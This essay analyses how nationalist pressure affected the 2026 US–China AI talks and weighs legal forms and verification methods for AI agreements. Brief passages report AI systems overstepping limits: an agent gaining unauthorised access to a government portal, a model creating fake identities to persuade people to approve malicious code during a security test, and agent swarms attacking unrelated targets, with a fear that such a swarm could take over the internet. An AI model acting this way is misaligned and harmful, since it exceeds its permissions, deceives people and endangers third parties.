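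Many more people dislike AI companies than dislike AI itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Some of these distrustful Americans must be nationalists, but the published results don't show how many or what those nationalists think of a deal with China.

### The missing experiment

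A cheap first step would be to repeat the Americans for Responsible Innovation question in two versions. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would read that Trump could force China to accept American rules. The other half would read that both countries would accept the same limits and each other's inspectors. The difference in support would show how much of the 77% depends on the US imposing its rules on China.

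To learn what nationalist opponents of AI companies think, researchers would have to survey enough of them. They could measure attitudes to sovereignty, trust in AI companies and hostility to China separately, a few weeks before the main survey so that these questions didn't influence later answers. If people who are both nationalist and hostile to the companies make up 15% of adults, an American sample the size of Lundgren and Tallberg's would include only about 300 of them, and the margin of error on each feature would grow from 1.3 points for the full sample to about 3.4 for this group. To find 2,000 of them, researchers would have to screen roughly 13,000 people.

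Each participant would then read one of three messages, chosen at random: a neutral description of AI, a message accusing AI companies of betraying the American people, or the same accusation with Bannon's demand to cut China off. With about 670 people reading each message, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of around eight percentage points on a single yes-or-no question, and smaller differences if each person judged several agreements.

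After the message, participants would choose between an AI agreement with China and no agreement at all. Lundgren and Tallberg's participants always had to pick one of two proposals, but a senator voting on a treaty can also prefer nothing. The agreement's features would vary at random:

- It would set up an incident hotline or cap the size of training runs.
- Governments would report on themselves, or American and Chinese inspectors would visit both countries.
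- China would get nothing extra, or it could buy more advanced chips.
- Trump would support the agreement with Bannon's backing or against his opposition.

If support for a cap with inspectors in both countries was higher after the message attacking the companies than after the neutral one, that would be direct evidence that nationalist opposition can widen the range of agreements that could win approval in the United States. If support rose after that message but fell once the demand to cut China off was added, hostility to China would be the obstacle. Activists such as Brendan Steinhauser, who attack the companies but want a verified deal, would then be more useful to a negotiator than Bannon.

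## What did nationalist pressure do to the US–China AI talks of 2026?

Nobody has run that experiment, but the US–China talks of 2026 are a rough test of the same question. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, while American nationalists attacked AI companies, China, or both. The talks did not clearly stall or shrink when the hawks were loudest, as they should have if hostility to China was holding the two governments back. Nor did they clearly track alarm about AI, as they should have if that alarm was pushing the governments forward.

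### Beijing: a plan to talk

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May and agreed, despite tense relations, that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Two days before Trump landed, federal prosecutors unsealed charges that a California mayor had acted as a Chinese agent.

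The leaders also agreed to set up a Board of Trade, where officials would look for tariffs that both countries could cut without touching strategic goods. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted few major new deals in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) and expected later meetings to manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai were more hopeful and thought the visit had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework". In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, specialists on Chinese technology were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve.

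On 21 July, Reuters reported that the two governments were planning the AI dialogue (Asia Times, 2026). The report came two months before Xi's visit to Washington and well before the Pro-Human Assembly.

### Washington: one agreement in two versions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese negotiators the weekend before Xi's state visit of 23–25 September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The two teams discussed AI alongside the economy and trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges".

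The two governments published nearly matching accounts of the outcome. The White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by" November, and a communication channel for incidents. China's official list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two items, with the next exchange "in" November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. This difference is trivial in itself, but it's a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

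Neither government defined what counted as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. A model that escaped a laboratory's control would presumably count. A criminal gang's use of a Chinese model to attack an American hospital might count too, but Beijing would probably deny responsibility.

The summit produced more definite commitments on trade, and on the lease of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta, than on AI. The leaders endorsed tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods on each side. Even so, progress on trade was slow. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the Board of Trade had begun operating that week, but other reports date its first meeting to 13 November. According to CBS News, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working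 groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen: two understandings from television interviews

On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun. Trump and Xi met again eight days later, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The evidence for two new AI understandings from that meeting comes from what Trump and Bessent told American television.

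Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him both as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and as saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, but the second might let drones choose the targets once a general had ordered an offensive.

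China's account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua mentioned neither guardrails nor military AI. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's account, but they also repeat a general principle that he had brought to Washington, as Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reported in September.

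| Outcome | Who has confirmed it | What nobody has defined |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | What it should lead to |
| Incident channel | Both governments, in writing | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | What the guardrails are |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview; Xi endorsed human control of AI in general | Which decisions, and how much involvement |

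The military understanding would be a shared red line, one step above a hotline on the ladder of coordination, if the two governments wrote it down. They did so with a similar agreement in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Bessent's version covers more than nuclear weapons but is less well confirmed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

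Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected them to deal with the tariff cuts and the trade truce, and didn't mention AI. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so any progress on AI would more likely come from the two leaders' meeting than from the wider summit.

### What did the China hawks change?

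Steve Bannon failed to get AI off the US–China agenda. At the Pro-Human Assembly, he called for a quarantine of China, but eight days later Xi arrived in Washington, and the two governments agreed to keep talking about AI.

Other Republicans had wanted a tougher meeting. Many expected Trump to put pressure on Xi, according to ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026). Before the visit, a former Trump administration official told Politico that there "isn't a deal to be had on AI" and might never be (Goddard, *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026). But these expectations and predictions don't show that anyone made Trump give up a larger deal.

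The available evidence suggests that the hawks did not make the administration retreat from a bigger goal for the talks. Before the summit, the Americans proposed an alert system for incidents, and they got roughly that in the form of an incident channel.

The firmest limit on the talks came from within the administration. After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", almost the same phrase Trump had used at the United Nations. These are appeals to national sovereignty, but they come from officials who support the AI companies. Kratsios had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies, a year before Bannon and Bernie Sanders shared a stage. Nationalism probably narrowed the talks,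 but the opponents of AI companies weren't the main source. Kratsios might also have been trying to reassure those opponents and other nationalists, in which case they had some influence because they were likely to complain.

Hawks can more plausibly take credit for the chip rules. The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The timing was bold, because a year earlier, as part of the trade truce, Washington had suspended a different export rule that China disliked.

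Hawks had been asking for tighter controls for years, though, so their pressure alone doesn't explain why the rule came out that week. A scandal at Nvidia may explain the timing better. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive on 12 November, amid unproven allegations of an affair with a Chinese spy. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that Beijing denied the woman was a spy. Three House committees arranged to interview Huang. The Star's *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (2026) also described a rift in Trump's cabinet over China policy. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the chip restrictions, but played down their differences after the trip.

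Nationalist opposition to AI companies could have mattered indirectly, because an allegation about one executive does more damage when much of the president's party already suspects the whole industry of disloyalty. But four days is very little time to write a complicated export rule, so officials had probably begun work on it before Huang resigned. The scandal could have brought the announcement forward or made it harder to postpone.

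Even with the new rule, the controls fell well short of Bannon's quarantine. Bessent confirmed that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, and he rejected economic decoupling. Trump had no plans to raise the Nvidia affair with Xi. The rule didn't spoil the meeting either. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders held hands and briefly hugged. The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. So a harder line on chips was compatible with talks about AI, at least while the talks required so little of either side.

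Trump's public position changed somewhat, though not in the direction the China hawks wanted. In September he dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race, according to ChinaTechNews. By November he favoured minimum guardrails agreed with Xi, but he also said in Shenzhen that he wouldn't allow strong regulation of super intelligence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches.

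### Did alarm about AI put it on the agenda?

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva under Biden, and Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026. The Pro-Human Assembly and Sanders's campaign for a treaty came in September, too late to have caused either.

Populist alarm began earlier than that, with the 2025 fight over state AI laws and the May 2026 letter on testing, but both efforts concerned domestic rules. Trump may have learned from them that many of his supporters distrusted AI companies, but there is no documented link between either effort and his decision to discuss AI with Xi.

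The September agreement also looks more like the work of security officials worried about accidents and attacks than a response to Sanders, Bannon or Brendan Steinhauser, whose main demand wasn't a hotline. The officials had plenty to worry about that summer. According to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June. An Anthropic model also created fake identities during a British security test and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

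More capable models gave officials another reason to talk. The administration had already held back two American models for assessment, and Bessent complained in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Officials could have had these concerns without populist pressure. But Bessent also saw them as a reason to compete, arguing that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

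The effect of the industry's own warnings on Washington is harder to separate from that of populist alarm. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", the heads of leading AI companies called for restraint in September. Dario Amodei argued that stricter regulation would require US–China cooperation, though he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. These warnings probably helped make AI the most anticipated subject of the September summit, but they also suited speakers who had been accusing the companies of recklessness for months.

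The trade truce explains the setting of the talks better than anything discussed above. Both governments wanted to preserve the truce, so their leaders kept meeting and needed results to announce each time. Bessent's team was already in regular contact with Chinese trade negotiators, and it took up AI in the same consultations. A dialogue on AI requires little of either government, offends few people at home and can be announced alongside results on tariffs and pandas. Without the truce, the same fears about AI might have led to speeches but no talks.

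Populists may still have helped by making the talks politically safer for Trump. Bannon was warning about the dangers of AI, which made it awkward for other Republicans to attack the president for discussing them with Xi. That may partly explain why the September agreement didn't provoke a revolt in his party. But fear of Trump had kept most Republican hawks quiet after the Beijing visit, and it could explain this silence too.

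### How did Beijing read the talks?

According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators gave two explanations in July for the American interest in AI talks. The first was that Washington feared it was losing the race, after China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai. The second was that Washington wanted to contain China. The commentators expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever it discussed with Beijing, and they thought new curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

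These readings suggest different tactics. If America is weak, China should talk but wait for better terms. If the talks are part of a plan to contain China, it should concede nothing that would slow its own laboratories. Both readings allow for dialogue, especially between equals, but give China no reason to accept a limit on training. China behaved roughly this way. The November chip rule then fitted the prediction of tighter controls.

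The suspicion was mutual. When Amodei called for slower development in September, the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called it "fearmongering" designed to give the United States the advantage, according to ChinaTechNews. Trump, meanwhile, was accusing people who shared Amodei's fears about AI of helping China. Both governments softened their language before the summit ended, and Xi told Trump they could work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

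Beijing also has a nationalist audience, but it is hard to observe. Comments in state media don't measure public opinion, because they show only what the authorities allow or encourage people to say, but they do suggest which kind of agreement would be easiest to defend at home. After Trump praised Shenzhen on his return to Washington, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, quoted Chinese observers who welcomed further cooperation provided that both countries upheld "equality, respect and mutual benefit". The Communist Party controls the newspaper that published the article, and the wording echoes the official formula of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". By that standard, Xi would find it very difficult to sign an agreement in which Trump forced China to accept American rules, the kind that polled so well among Republicans.

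American hostility to global rules also lets Xi present China as the more responsible power. Kratsios and Trump reject any move towards global governance, while Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI the day before the leaders met in Shenzhen. He gives up nothing by doing so, because nobody is offering him binding limits that he would have to accept or refuse.

### How much did each pressure matter?

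Hostility to China and to international control probably had a modest effect on the talks. It didn't stop the meetings or keep AI off the agenda. It partly explains why the administration offered only dialogue and an incident channel, but the officials who set that limit were mostly friendly to the AI companies and had held the same view before the populist campaign grew. Hawkish pressure may have contributed to the November chip rule, though the Nvidia scandal could also explain its timing.

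Populist alarm about AI probably had less effect. It didn't put AI on the agenda, though it may have made the September talks seem more urgent and easier for Trump to defend. Security incidents, more capable models and the trade truce would probably have produced a similar dialogue without this alarm.

The evidence on the agenda is fairly good, because the plan for a dialogue clearly came before the September campaign. The other evidence is weak, because it consists of public statements and the order of events, and officials seldom admit that they acted under pressure from a podcast host. The case that nationalists held the talks back would be much stronger if a leak showed that the US dropped a proposal for inspections after Republican hawks complained. An account from Bessent's team that Trump brought up guardrails because his supporters were worried would greatly strengthen the case that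 nationalists helped the talks.

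## What kinds of AI agreement can sovereignty-minded governments accept?

The Trump administration negotiates with China about AI but rejects international control of the technology. These positions are compatible if the administration mainly objects to giving an outside body authority over American companies. If so, it could accept an agreement that Washington and Beijing ran themselves, although an agreement strict enough to reduce frontier risks would still need inspections.

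### What Washington has refused

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said America "cannot and will not accept that" (Euronews, 2025). The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. But Vance was open to some international rules. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes him asking for regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it. Britain didn't sign either, although its Labour government was hardly nationalist. It wanted more clarity on global governance and more attention to national security (Newsday, 2025).

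The American position hardened at the United Nations that September. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* quotes his promise to protect "the independence and sovereignty of nations". Kratsios rejected global governance again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Daily Tribune (2026).

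Three months later Trump agreed with Xi to hold talks on AI, and by November the two governments had an incident channel and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, an understanding about military AI. The contrast was sharpest in September, when Trump was publicly rejecting the guardrails that his officials were discussing (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). AsiaOne reports that Bessent later counted the military understanding among the major achievements of Trump's Asian trip.

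So the administration doesn't object to every deal. But nothing it has agreed with China limits what an American company may build, and it might refuse a binding limit even if no international body were involved. In 2020 Trump withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty, although no outside body could overrule Washington under it. The treaty let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, and Trump complained that Russia was breaking it.

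### Four legal forms

Any agreement would need Xi's approval in China, whatever its legal form. In the United States, the form determines who can block the agreement and how easily the next president can withdraw from it.

A leaders' understanding is a promise without legal force, and leaders can make one quickly. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered with similar promises eight days later. Such promises are also easy to break. Barack Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. Chinese hacking of American firms seemed to fall for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

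An executive agreement binds the United States under international law without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The president can sometimes make one alone, or can ask both houses of Congress to approve it, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 for the part of SALT I that limited offensive missiles. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States agrees to significant limits on its armaments. It is unclear whether a cap on AI training would count as such a limit. A president would probably need Congress anyway to make private companies admit inspectors. Congress did this for chemical plants in 1998, with a law that included a procedure for obtaining warrants.

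Parallel national laws would let each country limit its own companies on condition that the other did the same. Bernie Sanders's bill has no such condition. Adding one would answer Republicans who say the United States would restrain itself while China raced ahead. This approach would also suit nationalists, because Congress would set the American limits.

Someone would still have to decide whether China had met the condition. Congress passed a conditional law of this kind in 1810, when Britain and France were both seizing American ships. Under the law, if one of them stopped, the United States would cut off trade with the other unless it stopped too. Napoleon's government promised to stop, and President James Madison accepted the promise. France kept seizing ships, and the ban on British trade helped lead to the War of 1812. A president eager for a deal could make the same mistake with China,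 and one who disliked the deal could escape the law by declaring that China had cheated.

A U.S. treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. Even a successful treaty can take months, as New START did when the Senate consented to it in December 2010, eight months after Obama signed it.

| Form | Speed | Who can block it in the United States | How the parties verify it | How a successor can leave |
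|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' understanding | Days or weeks | Hardly anyone except the president | Usually through their own intelligence | Ignore it |
| Executive agreement | Weeks or months, longer if Congress must approve | Congress, where its approval is necessary | By any method they agree, though inspecting companies may require a law | Usually by giving notice |
| Parallel national laws | Months or years | A House majority, 41 senators using the filibuster, or the president | Each government polices its own companies and judges the other's compliance | Ask Congress to repeal the law, or declare the other side in breach |
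| Treaty | Often a year or more | 34 senators | By any method they agree, usually with a law to carry it out | Give notice, probably without asking the Senate |

None of these forms offers much protection against a new president. While Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republicans warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump left the Iran deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. In 2019 he also left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had overwhelmingly approved. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the Senate, but no court has tested that law.

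An executive agreement that both houses approve is probably the best form for a strict deal. It gives Congress a say and can include the legal powers that inspectors need, but 34 senators can't block it as they could a treaty. Nixon's 1972 missile agreement took this form and had a five-year limit. A similar limit might reassure nationalists who fear a permanent commitment.

### Why strict limits need intrusive inspections

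Suppose a country gains G if it breaks an agreement without being caught and loses L if the other side catches it. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating benefits the country on average when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. To deter cheating, p must therefore be at least G / (G + L).

A duty to report large training runs doesn't stop anyone from training a model, so a country gains little by hiding a run. Suppose, with invented values, that a country gains G = 1 if it cheats undetected and loses L = 4 if it is caught. A 20% chance of detection is then enough to cancel the expected gain from cheating. A country that secretly broke a strict cap, however, could overtake a rival that was obeying it. If that raises G to 6 and L stays at 4, the chance of detection must be at least 60%.

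Reaching 60% is difficult. Imagine that China declares 200 data centres and American inspectors visit 18 a year, the number of inspections New START allowed each side. If China breaks the rules at ten of these sites, inspectors choosing sites at random have a 62% chance of visiting at least one of them in a year. The chance falls to 9% if China breaks the rules at only one declared site, and to zero if it does so only at a site it never declared. These figures assume that inspectors would recognise a breach at any site they visited.

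Improving the odds of detecting cheating requires more visits or deeper access. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that monitors would need to examine models, training data and proprietary code, and that governments are very unlikely to allow it. If American nationalists refuse China the same access, both countries end up with weak inspections that find no cheating even if it occurs. Inspections then can't disprove a senator's claim that China is cheating, and the agreement loses support. Talks on biological weapons inspections ran into a version of this problem in 2001.

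Better verification technology makes agreements easier to accept, but only up to a point. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks researchers have made real progress in making checks technically possible, but not in making suspicious governments trust them. A senator who thinks that China has tampered with the equipment may reject a method that engineers consider sound.

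### Checking computing power with fewer foreign inspectors

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". Companies could train models above a threshold of computing power only if audits didn't find the risk unacceptable. Each country's AI safety institute (a public body that tests models) would audit that country's models during development, and accredited private firms could check security and management. If the institutes found a model too dangerous, governments would have to make sure the company paused its development.

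Scher and colleagues' draft halt agreement relies on joint American and Chinese inspections. Under Scholefield and colleagues' plan, national institutes would instead do most of the testing and recognise one another's results, partly because an institute may get security clearance for the deepest tests only in its own country. Nationalists should find this easier to accept than joint inspections.

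Even so, their treaty gives an international network of institutes authority to pause development, so American nationalists could object that Chinese officials might help stop an American model. The drafters could let only the American institute halt an American company, but then China would have to trust its judgement. Tests of AI models are also too unreliable to settle a dispute. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

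The halt agreement has a similar weakness. MIRI, whose researchers drafted it, says in its *Summary* (2026) that the agreement's technical body would update the main thresholds as AI developed. A sovereignty-minded government could insist on approving each change. But the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, so whenever the two governments failed to agree on an update, the existing limits would allow more capable AI.

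#### National inspectors and shared data

New START shows how two rivals can check each other without an international inspectorate. American and Russian officials inspected each other's bases, and the governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, cites the earlier START treaties to answer the worry about cheating. A government that doesn't believe its rival's promises has more reason to want an agreement it can check. New START also shows the limits of this method, since inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

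A milder version would keep foreigners out of most buildings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. American evaluators could record how much computation each run used and send China the totals, but not the model. Chinese officials could choose at short notice which records to examine more closely. They would still rely on Americans to record the figures honestly, so this version suits a reporting agreement better than a strict cap.

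#### Chip registries

Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for chipmakers and sellers to report every transfer of AI chips, and for an international registry to list each chip by its identifier. Each government could instead keep its own register and give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the register but no longer matches it if anyone alters an entry. Before visiting a data centre, inspectors would ask for the entries covering that site and see no others. They would check those entries against the fingerprint, then count the chips at the site.

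American hawks already support some tracking. In May 2025 Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check the location of advanced chips sold abroad. But two months later Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "back doors" for tracking or remote control. Nvidia denied that they did. So nationalists in each country may welcome tracking only when it applies to the other country. A registry would also miss chips that a government never registered, and adding identifiers to existing chips could mean modifying or replacing them.

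#### Remote monitoring

Governments can use satellites to look for large data centres and their heat without anyone's permission. The 1972 American–Soviet treaty on missile defences protected this kind of monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites. Governments can also study power consumption, customs records and payments.

Scholefield and colleagues rate customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible way to verify an agreement, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally devices built into chips. The most feasible methods are also among the easiest for nationalists to accept, because they put no foreigners in American buildings. But these methods can't show what a data centre is computing and would probably miss small ones. Governments could use them to verify an agreement to declare large data centres, but not a strict cap on training.

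### "Talk, but don't sign anything"

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advised Trump to talk to China but not to sign anything. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before he flew to Beijing in May 2026, recommended that the two countries discuss shared concerns, set up channels for crises and work towards a consensus on military AI. By November Trump had done roughly what the paper advised.

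R Street Institute's first warning comes from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. It argues that when Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, the countries still obeying the treaty had already organised their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. This is a fair warning about AI, since a country that had closed data centres couldn't replace them quickly. But the US navy in 1934 was still smaller than the treaty allowed, so the treaty wasn't the main thing limiting it.

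Sovereignty-minded governments can accept an agreement that automatically releases them from its limits if another country exceeds them. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a naval treaty with an "escalator clause", which let them build bigger ships if an outsider exceeded the limits. Japan later refused to say how large its new battleships were, and in 1938 the three countries raised their limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. An AI agreement could work the same way. If China trained a model with three times the permitted computing power, American companies could immediately do the same.

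Such a clause would make an agreement easier to sell to nationalists, but it has three weaknesses:

- Somebody must decide that a breach has occurred. A joint council could deadlock, but if each government decides for itself, a false alarm could end the agreement.
- The clause does nothing about a breach that nobody detects. Japan's new battleships were in fact more than 60,000 tons, far above even the higher limit.
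- A country can use its release quickly only if it has kept enough chips to resume training. Those same chips would make it easier to cheat.

Raising the cap step by step, as the naval powers did, would limit the harm from a false alarm. Trade penalties could also deter cheating without restarting the race. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that the United States should be ready to threaten China with trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. They also warn that Beijing won't accept permanent second place, so a release clause would have to protect both countries equally.

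R Street Institute's second warning is that the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention. But that convention had no inspections, so its failure is at least as much an argument for verification as against signing. R Street Institute answers that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a model is a poor measure of its ability. Both drafts instead count the computation used in training, which MIRI thinks governments can control through the few companies that AI chips depend on. The objection still has some force as algorithms improve.

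McBride and Thierer go further and argue that safety agreements will never bind illiberal states, because such states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. Thierer also works for R Street, so the two articles aren't independent. The Soviet Union was illiberal, yet it destroyed missiles under the INF Treaty, and American inspectors checked that it did. Decades later, the United States accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned. This record suggests that an authoritarian government will keep an agreement while it benefits from it and expects the other side to detect violations, but may not keep it forever.

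### Waiting for a crisis

Leicht doubts that the politics will ever favour an agreement made in advance. The United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help, and neither great power wants to expose its best models to inspection. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is for. The European Union's AI Act began as technical market regulation but nearly failed after ChatGPT turned AI into a question of economic strategy. After two years of treaty negotiations, leaders might no longer care about the same risks.

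Leicht expects narrow agreements after a crisis, such as a major cyberattack or the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors. The model for these agreements is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and won the support of China and Russia. Leicht therefore advises researchers to prepare short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt in an emergency.

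The talks of 2026, held after Leicht wrote, partly support this view. Leicht had predicted that Washington would want little more on AI than bilateral deals, and the incident channel followed a summer of alarming accidents. Amodei describes one in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt, so the channel also suggests that governments may act before a catastrophe, though so far only on something as modest as a hotline.

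Supporters of treaties concede some of this. Scher and colleagues say in the published version of their draft agreement that the political will for one doesn't yet exist, and they offer the draft as a guide for research and policy. Scholefield and colleagues admit that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents in the meantime to give governments evidence to act on. They still prefer a treaty to voluntary standards, because the possible harm is severe and no country can keep it within its borders.

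The main disagreement is whether the first disaster would leave time to respond. Governments could still negotiate after a cyberattack, but they might not be able to after losing control of a much more capable system. Amodei feared in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. Leaders in a crisis could agree to a cap overnight, but they couldn't verify it without a list of data centres, trained inspectors and some idea of who owned the chips. Even the ambitious draft by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days to register the large clusters.

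Congress could create a chip register and a testing agency now under American law, without admitting foreign inspectors. Many nationalist opponents of AI companies already want testing, and China hawks want to know where the chips are. China would have to do the same for its data centres. If both countries did, an emergency agreement could begin with an exchange of registers instead of a four-month search.
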